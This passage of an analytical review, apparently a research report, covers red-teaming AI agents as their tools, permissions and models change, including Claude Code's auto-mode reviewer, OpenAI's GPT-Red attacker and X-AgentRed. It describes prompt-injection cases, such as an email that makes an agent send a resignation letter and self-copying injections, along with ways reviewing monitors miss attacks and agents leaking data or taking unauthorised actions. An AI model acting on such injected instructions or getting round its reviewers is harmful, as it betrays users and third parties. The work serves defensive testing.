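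Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could switch this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that these experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption can come too late for an action that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer.

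The comparison is also between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew too. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users were also giving the agent more freedom or harder work. A developer who retested the agent only when the model changed would have missed the changes between releases.

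Users also loosened permissions bit by bit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules were much broader than they looked. For instance, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program in practice lets it do almost anything the user's own account can do.

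### When automatic approval became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a second language model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on these plans. Its current guide, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for recent versions of Claude Code on every plan.

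Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes the model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. The reviewing model receives these actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, so the explanations cannot lead it to approve an action. Some actions skip the review, including reading files and editing files in the current project. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

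Anthropic justified the switch by comparing auto mode with people. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and once in each session it replaced a normal approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers also became less careful as a session went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

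The testers may have been less careful than they would be in their own work, because they were in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. But people at work do not seem very careful either. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous ones people let through.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In addition, a language model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

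Making auto mode the default probably made the agent safer for people who click "approve" without reading, but it may have made it less safe for those who read every request. In March, Anthropic's engineers tested auto mode on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real work, and it let 17% of them through. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that auto mode was arguably worse than careful manual review of every action.

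In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that automatic review is better than constant questions but wanted more independent evidence. Willison described a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running its tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but it downloads a program that steals data.

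The reviewing model also changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic improved the model, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A developer who retested only the old failures would not have found the new ones.

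None of these tests covered the kind of downstream harm that the IBM developers overlooked. A similar reviewing model would probably let the office assistant tell a manager about a colleague's weekly clinic visits, because the answer deletes nothing and stays inside the firm.

### What should trigger a new test

The change of default gave Claude Code more autonomy, but according to Anthropic's figures, harmful actions became less likely for the average user. Developers therefore can't assume that loosening control always makes an agent more dangerous. It is safer to retest after any change that could affect the agent's actions or their consequences, without waiting for signs of danger.

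To apply that rule, a developer could extend content-binding from descriptions to the whole agent. Each red-team result would come with a hash of the model version, tool definitions, permission settings and data connections that were in place during the test. Five kinds of change would then call for a new test:

1. A changed tool. This includes a new or withdrawn tool, a different description or set of inputs, and a server that has moved to another host. Kraishan would have clients ask the user for fresh consent after such a move. Reinstalling a server should count as well, even at the same version.
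2. A changed permission. The office assistant needs new privacy tests when an administrator opens the department's shared drive to it, although its tools are the same as before. Rules that users write for themselves count too. A developer can't test every combination of them, but can at least test the standard settings and the loosest ones that users are allowed to choose.
3. A changed default. Many users never touch their settings, so a new default can alter how the agent behaves for most of them on the same day. Tests in which a simulated user approves each action say little about an agent that no longer asks.
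4. A changed data connection. Once the firm has linked the assistant's meeting notes to the supplier's database, the test has to follow the data to the supplier.
5. A new model. This applies to any model that reviews the agent's actions as well as to the one that runs the agent.

Agents that rewrite their own memory or instructions can also change without any of these events. Hashes can't detect a change in an online service behind a tool, such as the documentation recommender whose answers drifted for weeks. Developers therefore also need a counterpart to Bharti's sweep, in which they repeat all the tests at fixed intervals even if nothing appears to have changed.

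With ten typical servers, the first trigger alone could go off in most months. Running a full red-team campaign each time would be expensive, partly because the developer would also have to analyze how each new tool links to the others. The developer could instead run a small set of tests on the changed part immediately and leave the rest for the next sweep. That would be enough for a corrected spelling in a tool's description, but not for a tool that can send files outside the firm, because the danger may come from how the assistant combines it with unchanged tools.

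## OpenAI's automated attacker for the Atlas browser

A company can run red teaming continuously instead of only for new releases. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that it launched in October 2025. In agent mode, Atlas could read pages, click and type as its user would, often in accounts the user was already logged in to.

### From attack to update

Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or a web page override the user's, is one of the most serious threats to such an agent. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). For example, an agent asked to summarise an email can end up following instructions contained in it.

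OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

1. A language model proposes an attack. OpenAI trained this model by reinforcement learning, which means that it rewarded successful attacks so that the model improved with practice.
2. A simulator shows how the agent would respond to the attack and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise its attack, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
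3. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful attacks and keep to the user's task. Its engineers also use the records to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring.
4. OpenAI releases the new version to users and keeps looking for attacks that work.

In one attack that OpenAI found and demonstrated, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the inbox contained a malicious email. The agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, the attacking model also found strategies that neither the company's human red team nor outside researchers had reported.

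The loop therefore worked from end to end at least once. The attacking model found a new class of attack, and OpenAI retrained the agent and sent the update to every Atlas user. But OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests covered, or how often the new version mistook a harmless email for an attack. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell how much safer the update made Atlas.

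OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. Eriksen wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. That doesn't show the loop failed, because such attacks could still have become rarer.

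### GPT-Red and the first figures over time

OpenAI published a trend in July 2026, when it announced a stronger attacking model called GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack that worked, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing the user's task. The training used about as much computing power as the equivalent stage for OpenAI's main models.

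GPT-Red works within the limits a real outsider would face. It can change only one tool's response or a small set of unprotected files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. Some of its practice tasks use screenshots of web pages, as Atlas did.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacking model kept using a narrow range of tricks, much as DeepMind's question-writing model had kept returning to "invisible" in 2022. Adding more defenders gave it an incentive to find the particular weaknesses of each. Variety also matters when attacks are used to train agents to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may be the same attack repeated.

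OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, on scenarios from a 2025 public challenge, GPT-Red found a working attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Much of this advantage probably comes from testing attacks on the target beforehand. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it first, and much better when it could practise on the target.

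Attacks that GPT-Red developed in simulation can also work on real agents. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulated copy of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released in July. The failure rates that OpenAI and Wallace and colleagues report for this model vary widely from test to test:

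| Test | How often GPT-5.6 failed |
|---|---|
| Attacks written by people for the 2025 challenge | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct attacks, which arrive in the chat itself | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks on the challenge scenarios | Below 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Below 10% |
| Difficult attacks and scenarios kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red on the same challenge scenarios against each model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model. This trend is more informative than any single figure in the table, none of which is the model's harm rate. Attacks that imitate the model's reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. These tests left out the other safeguards in a released product, so real attackers should succeed less often.

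But GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks before GPT-Red tested it, so the low rates partly measure how well the model learned to resist this one attacker. Keeping some scenarios out of training only partly solves this problem, because GPT-Red also wrote the attacks in those scenarios. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

Grading errors also matter more as failures become rarer. In the test with attacks written by people, the only apparent success was a grading error. Suppose an agent fails on 5 of 10,000 attacks, and the grader wrongly records a failure in one of every 1,000 attacks that the agent resists. The grader will record about 15 failures, about 10 of them false. If the agent then improves until it fails on only one attack, the grader will still record about 11.

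An agent can also appear safer because it refuses more requests. OpenAI checked for this and reported that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected.

### New attacks and a new product

The list of attacks to look for has kept growing. On 27 June, GPT-Red found prompt injections that copy themselves, as Cross (2026) describes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. In one case, an agent replying to an email included the malicious instructions in its reply, where the recipient's agent might read them. OpenAI saw this only in simulation and published the finding about three months later. OpenAI also made self-copying an explicit goal in GPT-Red's training so that future models would learn to resist such attacks.

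The product changed even more. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes a successor that can browse and also connects to email, calendars, customer databases and workplace chat. On a desktop computer, it can also use local files and operate other programs. Users can schedule it to work while they are away. OpenAI's release notes (2026) list a new model on 26 October and connections to Apple's iCloud mail and calendar the next day.

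A loop like OpenAI's can adapt to such changes if its engineers build practice tasks for the new tools. But the published trend compares successive models. It doesn't show how much the risk rises when an agent keeps the same model but gains access to a user's calendar, the kind of change an office assistant's developer would most often need to test.

### What automation does to cost

OpenAI can afford to train its own attacking model, but most developers can't. Tools that run existing attacks may make frequent testing affordable for them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) present an agent that takes a plain-language description of what to test, then chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the results. They say this cuts the work from weeks to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the tool.

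In the case study, the agent pursued 68 harmful goals against Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, and ran 674 attacks in about three hours. The operator only had to describe the objectives and review the results, without writing any code.

The time saving is plausible, but the case study doesn't measure it. Dheekonda and colleagues did not time experts doing the same job by hand or compare the agent's choice of attacks with the experts'. Their estimate that a full assessment would take days is based on their company's own experience. The target model only produced text, so the three hours don't include building the simulated inboxes, files and accounts that a test of the office assistant would need.

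The results also need checking. The reported success rate is 85%, but only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5%, fully succeeded. Another 20 partly succeeded, and the target model refused 253. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" the tool recorded, so at least 152 of these must come from attacks that the target model refused. The same language model wrote the attacks and judged the replies. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that such judges can exaggerate severity, and their tool lets a person correct the verdicts. If that person spent two minutes on each of the 573 findings, the review would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the tests.

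Automation therefore makes the attacks easier to repeat, but much of the work of interpreting them remains. A developer could run the tests every night and have a person review only the findings that did not appear the night before. That would suit small changes to tools, although it relies on the automated judge to identify which findings are new.

Replaying old attacks would miss many failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a system that uses each result to choose the next test. The system returns to areas where the target has failed, but also keeps trying areas it has tested less. It found a higher rate of failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did, for every target with a baseline.

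The Microsoft researchers caution that these rates don't estimate how often failures happen in real use, because the system is designed to concentrate on weak spots. The rates can also rise just because the tester has improved, so a developer would need to run a fixed set of tests for comparison alongside the adaptive search.

### Harm without an attacker

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model. The Atlas loop looks for these attacks. GPT-Red's training also includes users who try to override a developer's rules or get forbidden help. In every case, someone is trying to make the model do something it shouldn't.

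The office assistant can tell a manager about a colleague's weekly clinic visits without anyone attacking it. GPT-Red's training rewards a defender for resisting planted instructions and completing the user's task, so it would reward an answer like this. Running the loop more often would not reveal the harm, because the loop does not count the answer as a failure.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to pay for continuous testing against hijacking, because few people would leave a browser logged in to their email if it might resign on their behalf. The manager, by contrast, is a satisfied customer. The Atlas programme shows that a company will keep testing for harms that threaten its product, but gives no reason to expect the same effort for other harms.

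A developer could use the same method to look for other harms by changing the attacker's goal and the judge's instructions. Jung and colleagues' search already starts from harmless requests. Microsoft's system lets users choose the list of risks, and the standard list includes permission creep and the loss of human oversight, neither of which requires an outside attacker.

People sometimes discover what to add to such a list by using the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, which the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. They saw failures that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. This worked because people who were affected by the failures, or were close to those affected, could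 report them to the developer. The colleague who visits the clinic may be unable to report a harm, because they don't use the assistant in that conversation and may never learn that the manager asked.

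## X-AgentRed, a search for harm across connected services

In October 2026, Jung and colleagues at Meta published X-AgentRed, which starts from an ordinary request and looks for harm that builds up as an agent moves between services such as email, file storage and payments. OpenAI's loop, by contrast, looks for people who try to misuse or hijack an agent. X-AgentRed derives its tests from an analysis of the agent's tools, so in principle a developer could update the tests whenever the tools change.

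### How permitted steps add up to harm

Access controls usually check one action at a time. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a summary for executives. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. The agent has permission for every step, but it has emailed out salary data meant for internal use. Jiang and colleagues call this "permission laundering".

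Their remedy is to attach to each piece of data a list of the places it may still go. When the agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could. If the salaries may appear on the user's screen but not in an email, a summary that draws on them may not be emailed either. In tests with five models, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded without this rule and fewer than 5% with it. But the rule depends on correct descriptions of what each tool does. It blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, and only 27.3% when they were naive.

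Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured how much testers miss when they check components separately. They studied skills, which are reusable modules that tell an agent how to do a particular job. In one set of tests, one skill only found a target, and another acted on it. The skills caused almost no harm separately, but the harm rate reached 33.6% when they were combined. In another set, the agent read advisory notes before deciding on a request. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%, because the agent could mistake a remark such as "this request appears documented" for permission.

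Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path as a × q, where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability that the path, once taken, ends in harm. If the office assistant takes a path in 2% of its sessions and 30% of those end in a leak, the risk is 0.6% per session. A red-teaming system writes scenarios that push the agent onto the path, so its results give some information about q and very little about a.

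### From a list of tools to a graph

An X-AgentRed scenario must include a safe way to fulfil the user's harmless request, and the user must not ask for or authorise the target harm.

Jung and colleagues argue that language models, when simply asked for such scenarios, favour the tool combinations that appeared most often in their training data and so neglect combinations that involve new services. X-AgentRed therefore chooses the tools before it writes the scenario. A red-teaming model reads the description of each tool and lists its preconditions, its effects and the harms it could lead to. It then links one tool to another if an effect of the first can meet a precondition of the second. For example, creating a document can meet a sharing tool's need for an existing document. The sharing tool also needs permission to change who can see the document, which reading the document doesn't provide.

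In the experiment, the graph had 914 tools and 29,367 links. About 3.5% of the 834,482 ordered pairs of tools have a link, and the average tool leads to about 32 others. If every tool led to exactly 32 others, following the links would reduce the number of possible five-call sequences from about 638 trillion to about a billion.

A link means only that one tool can help another run. The second tool may have other preconditions, which the starting state or earlier steps must meet.

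Other researchers build similar graphs from different evidence. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) uses the source code of 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools, and tests suspected problems in an isolated computer environment. That scale suggests that the number of tools alone doesn't rule out this approach. *T-MAP* (2026) learns its links from attacks on running agents, and its graphs concentrate on a few common links. A graph learned that way would contain nothing about a tool that a supplier has just added, whereas X-AgentRed can place a new tool in its graph as soon as the tool has a description.

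### Working backwards from a leaked report

In the example of the leaked report, the user asks the agent to email it to the client contact in a shared document. X-AgentRed would look for the harmful path from the end. It picks a target harm, here a leak of sensitive information, and then a tool that could cause it, such as the email tool. From there it repeatedly picks, at random, a tool with a link into the current one:

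1. The email tool needs a file to attach, which the export tool can supply.
2. The export tool needs to know which file to export, which the tool that lists the drive's files can supply.
3. When the walk reaches its maximum length, X-AgentRed reverses it. The result runs forwards: list the files, export one, send it.

The email also needs an address from the contacts tool, which in turn needs a name from the shared document. A walk follows only one link at each step, so it might find either the branch that supplies the file or the one that supplies the address. The red-teaming model fills in whatever is missing when it writes the scenario.

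To write the scenario, the model also chooses one of twelve factors that could make the path harmful, including prompt injection, abuse of privileges and a failure of human oversight. Jung and colleagues attribute the leaked report to a manipulated link between services. For instance, someone might have replaced the client's name in the shared document with an outsider's. The agent could still avoid the leak by noticing that the contact isn't the client and checking with the user before sending anything.

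The target agent then works on the request with simulated tools. If no harm follows, a model playing the user reads the agent's replies and writes another request, and this repeats until harm occurs or the scenario reaches its turn limit. The judges found evidence of harm in the opening turn of 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% by the end. Each request has to look harmless, but the model chooses it with a leak in mind, which a real user wouldn't do. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary requests can cause these harms, but not how often ordinary users would make those requests in that order. It also doesn't separate the effect of choosing requests this way from the effect of giving the agent more work.

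One confirmed case involved a disputed subscription. The user asked the agent to check a customer's corrected charge and refunds, look up the order and send a closing summary to the billing team. The path took twelve steps across four services. The agent posted the customer's name, address, purchases, payments and internal complaint details in the team's chat channel, which an outside debt-collection company could also read. The customer had no part in the conversation. So X-AgentRed can find some harms to people outside the conversation, at least when the harm is a disclosure that appears in the record.

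### What the search learns from each run

When X-AgentRed swaps tools after a harmful run, it keeps the steps that caused the harm and replaces others with neighbouring tools in the graph. In one case, the agent read a meeting note, located a company vehicle and unlocked it. X-AgentRed swapped the tool that read the note for a different lookup tool, and the agent again unlocked an unattended vehicle, this time in a public garage.

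When X-AgentRed repairs a harmless run, it corrects the precondition that stopped the agent and updates the links in the graph. One scenario about a company's funds failed because a database query lacked an authenticated source. After X-AgentRed added the missing steps, the agent posted details of the holdings to a channel with 214 members. These corrections stay in the graph, where later scenarios can use them.

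Variations on harmful runs caused harm 27.7% of the time, repaired runs 15.5%, and new random paths through the graph 18.0%. The rate for variations is unsurprisingly high, since each one started from a scenario that had already caused harm. Variations and repairs together could fill at most half of each batch after the first, or 40% of all scenarios, and they accounted for about a third of the confirmed harms.

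The graph therefore seems to matter more than the feedback. Random paths alone did nearly as well as the whole system, which averaged 19.2%. This helps developers who want to test an agent with little effort after a small change, because random paths need no earlier results. The feedback may matter more in campaigns longer than these, which ran only five batches of 50 scenarios on each agent.

### Results on four agents

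Jung and colleagues tested four agents in 30 simulated services with 914 tools in total. The services ranged from a project tracker with 125 tools to a clock with one. X-AgentRed wrote 250 scenarios for each agent.

The researchers compared X-AgentRed with two earlier systems. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. It runs the chain to check that it works, then writes innocent-looking requests that lead the agent through it. *TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) breaks openly harmful tasks into smaller ones that a coding agent is less likely to refuse, so a test that accepts only harmless requests puts *TRACE* at a disadvantage.

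| Model running the agent | HPR with X-AgentRed | HPR with STAC | HPR with TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |

X-AgentRed found the most harm in every agent. Jung and colleagues report that its harmful path rate (HPR) was 1.77 times STAC's, which is the mean of the four agents' ratios (1.27, 1.88, 1.40 and 2.55, in the table's order). Dividing the average HPRs in the table gives 1.83 instead.

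The same method gives a more misleading result for the comparison with TRACE. The reported gain is 10.36-fold, but X-AgentRed found 192 harmful scenarios and TRACE found 27, a gain of about sevenfold. Most of the difference comes from the Claude agent, where X-AgentRed found 19 harmful scenarios and TRACE found one. If TRACE had found one more on that agent, the average ratio would have dropped from 10.4 to about 8.

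The lead over STAC also varies by agent. With GLM-5.2, X-AgentRed found 79 harmful scenarios and STAC found 31. With Claude, the counts were 19 and 15, and chance could easily account for a gap of four. Jung and colleagues ran each combination of method and agent only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

Differences between the agents are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools' replies, so it may have been better than the other agents at spotting trouble in those scenarios. DeepSeek's agent could accept only 256 tools at a time, so the researchers gave it the tools each scenario needed and filled the remaining places with others. It therefore had fewer irrelevant tools to choose from than the other three agents.

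STAC's success rate in Meta's test was only 10.5%, although Li and colleagues had reported an average of 91.2%. In their tests, the agent received a ready-made conversation in which it had apparently carried out every step except the last, and the attacker knew what data the simulated services held. When Li and colleagues moved to real MCP tools and gave the attacker only the tools' descriptions, the success rate was 35.5%. In Meta's test, the agent had to carry out every step itself, the models were newer, and the two judges also had to agree that the requests were harmless. The fall from 91.2% to 10.5% is therefore much stronger evidence of differences between the tests than of agents becoming safer.

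### How much of the toolset the search reached

An agent tested with X-AgentRed used an average of 41.5% of the available tools at least once, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Tool use was also less concentrated with X-AgentRed, where the ten most-used tools made up 24.3% of use, compared with 43.2% for STAC and 48.9% for TRACE.

Part of this breadth comes from longer runs. X-AgentRed scenarios averaged 23.2 tool calls, compared with 7.8 for STAC and 3.3 for TRACE, and an agent that makes more calls tends to use more tools. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate diversity from length. They also found that longer planned paths weren't consistently more harmful, perhaps because each extra step gives the agent another chance to detect a problem.

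Even so, coverage of 41.5% means that the average agent never used about 535 of the 914 tools. If a developer adds a typical tool, a campaign of 250 scenarios has a 58.5% chance of never using it. To focus the tests on what has changed, the developer could start the backward walks from the new tool or discard paths that don't pass through it. The graph makes this easy, but Jung and colleagues did not test it.

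A single use is also a weak standard for counting a tool as covered. The assistant's file-sharing tool would meet it if the agent had shared a lunch menu with a colleague, even if no scenario had involved both the tool and a salary table.

### What a changed tool costs

Jung and colleagues list the upkeep of the graph as a limitation. Adding one tool creates 1,828 ordered pairs to consider, because the new tool could link to each of the 914 existing tools and each of them could link to it. At the current density, about 64 of these pairs would be links.

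A language model can consider several pairs of tools in one call. X-AgentRed needed an average of 22.1 calls to prepare each scenario, or 22,100 for all 1,000, including the calls to build the graph. If the red-teaming model compared all 834,482 pairs, it must have handled at least about 38 per call on average. At that rate, adding one tool would take fewer than 50 calls, plus the analysis of the tool itself.

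Rechecking takes more calls when many tools change at once. If 46 of the 914 tools, or 5%, change in a month, every pair that includes a changed tool needs to be checked again. That is about 82,000 pairs, or 10% of the total. The share of pairs is roughly double the share of tools because either tool in a pair may have changed. At the same rate as before, checking these pairs would take up to about 2,200 calls.

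Writing and running the scenarios probably takes more calls than keeping the graph current. At 22.1 calls each, 250 scenarios need about 5,500 preparation calls. A developer with one agent would need more, because Jung and colleagues divided the calls for building the graph among four agents. Without that division, the total would be between 5,500 and 22,100 calls. STAC needed 55 calls per scenario and TRACE 103.24, so X-AgentRed still needs the fewest preparation calls of the three.

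These figures exclude the tests themselves. At an average of 23.2 tool calls per scenario, a language model has to write about 5,800 simulated tool replies, and two judges have to give 500 verdicts. The target agent also has to run in every scenario. A large company could afford this every week. A small firm with an office assistant would more likely run the full campaign a few times a year and test only the changed tools in between.

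Some changes wouldn't alter the graph. For example, when an administrator gives the office assistant access to the department's shared drive, the file-search tool's description doesn't change, so neither does its place in the graph. X-AgentRed would find the new danger only if someone added the shared drive, with realistic contents, to the scenarios' starting state.

### A search tested on fixed tools

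The full title of the X-AgentRed paper refers to red teaming in "evolving" ecosystems, and Jung and colleagues call the system "self-evolving". In the experiment, only the search evolved. The same 914 tools were available in every scenario, and no supplier changed what any of them did.

The results are therefore good evidence that the graph helps a red team search a large toolset broadly, but they don't show that X-AgentRed can follow an agent through changes. To test this, researchers could build the graph for 25 services, add five more with known dangers, and measure how soon the system found those dangers and what resources it used. They could also make an existing tool safer and see whether the measured harm went down.

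The closest evidence on unfamiliar tools comes from *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper whose system also writes its tests from an agent's list of tools. Before writing a new test, a language model looks at the earlier tests for the same risk and tries to reach the harm by a different route. This produced an average of 28.4 different sequences of tool calls for each agent and risk category, compared with 18.3 when the model wrote each test without seeing the others.

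Zhou and colleagues then trained a small model to turn these tests into stronger attacks. Training improved its results on every group of agents, including those with tools it wasn't trained on. It fell behind DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without the special training, only on agents whose tools were all new. So a red team that relies on a trained attacker could measure a lower harm rate after an update simply because the attacker is less effective against the new tools. X-AgentRed avoids some of this risk because it doesn't retrain its model, but it still depends on how well that model interprets an unfamiliar tool's description.

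*SIRAJ* used only simple simulated environments, and its tests include openly harmful requests. *Agent vs. Agent* (Kulkarni, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also includes such requests. Its method generates harmful tasks, and the code to score them, from the definitions of any set of tools. In an experiment with 174 tools, the target agents refused at least 94% of the tasks as first written. A system that starts with harmless requests spends less effort on getting past refusals, and its tests are closer to the office assistant's normal work.

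*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a graph, but its graph records facts that an attacker has learned. If the attacker finds a customer number in one system, it can use that number in another. DREAM chooses each step from a library of 1,986 prepared actions in 349 simulated environments, and backtracks when one fails. Over 68% of its long attack chains succeeded against 12 agents. DREAM is a good model of a determined intruder who explores a company's systems, but it's less suited to an agent that keeps changing, because somebody has to generate actions for every new service before the search can use it.

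### Harms that don't start from a tool

X-AgentRed looks for ten kinds of harm:

- leaks of sensitive information
- economic harm
- lost or corrupted data
- unauthorised access
- exhausted computing resources
- physical harm
- misinformation and deception
- unauthorised actions
- reputational damage
- psychological harm

X-AgentRed's confirmed cases include at least one of each kind of harm. Most of these harms would also worry a product's owner, but they can hurt outsiders too, such as the customer in the billing dispute.

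The list doesn't include job loss, unfair treatment of a group, or the unwelcome use of personal data by someone who has permission to see it. A developer could add job loss, but the search would have nowhere to start. Each backward walk begins at a tool that could cause the target harm, and an office assistant has no tool that dismisses a secretary, because a manager makes that decision outside the system.

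The definition of a scenario excludes other downstream harms. The user must neither request nor authorise the harm, so X-AgentRed looks for cases in which the agent fails its user or breaks a safety rule. If an employer buys the assistant in order to employ fewer people, the job losses don't qualify because the employer asked for them. The colleague's weekly clinic visits are a less clear case. The scenario might qualify, because the manager asked who had been least available and didn't ask for anyone's medical appointments. The judges would then have to decide whether telling a manager something the manager already had permission to see counts as a leak.

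Using several of these systems together would not fill the gap, because their lists of harms share a source. Zhou and colleagues adapted seven categories from Agent-SafetyBench, an earlier collection of safety tests, and Jung and colleagues drew on the same collection and three other sources. The eight categories used by Lu and colleagues are almost the same as Zhou's seven, and none of the three lists includes job loss.

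## SafeAudit and what a safety test leaves out

A red team can make an agent use every one of its tools and still miss most of the harm those tools can do. The office assistant is doing its job when it emails a contract to a client, but it leaks a confidential document if it emails the same contract to the client's competitor. Both runs use the same tools in the same order with the same permissions, so their tool coverage is identical. Harm coverage would be the share of all possible harmful situations that a set of tests includes, but it can't be calculated directly because nobody has a complete list of those situations.

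*SafeAudit*, a system from Purdue University, estimates part of what a safety test leaves out. It works out which rules would prevent the failures in an existing test, then looks for new failures that those rules don't prevent.

### Using a tool without finding its dangers

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) describes an agent whose user wanted to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the wallet address in a saved note. The note contained two addresses. The agent assumed the first was correct and went ahead with the withdrawal, which may be impossible to reverse. If a tester had put only one address in the note, the agent would have used the same tools and done nothing wrong.

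Covering more tools doesn't guarantee that a red team finds more harm, either. In the comparison by Jung and colleagues, TRACE reached more tools than STAC but found only about a quarter as many harmful scenarios.

Tests of ordinary code have a similar problem, because they can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used agent systems. They focused on the code that handles the language model's output and planted small faults in it. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and caught 34% of the faults. Lines the tests never ran explain only some of the missed faults. The tests for one system, Kimi Code, ran 93% of the lines and still caught only 71% of the faults.

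### From chains of tool calls to user scenarios

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, introduced SafeAudit in March. It writes new scenarios in two stages.

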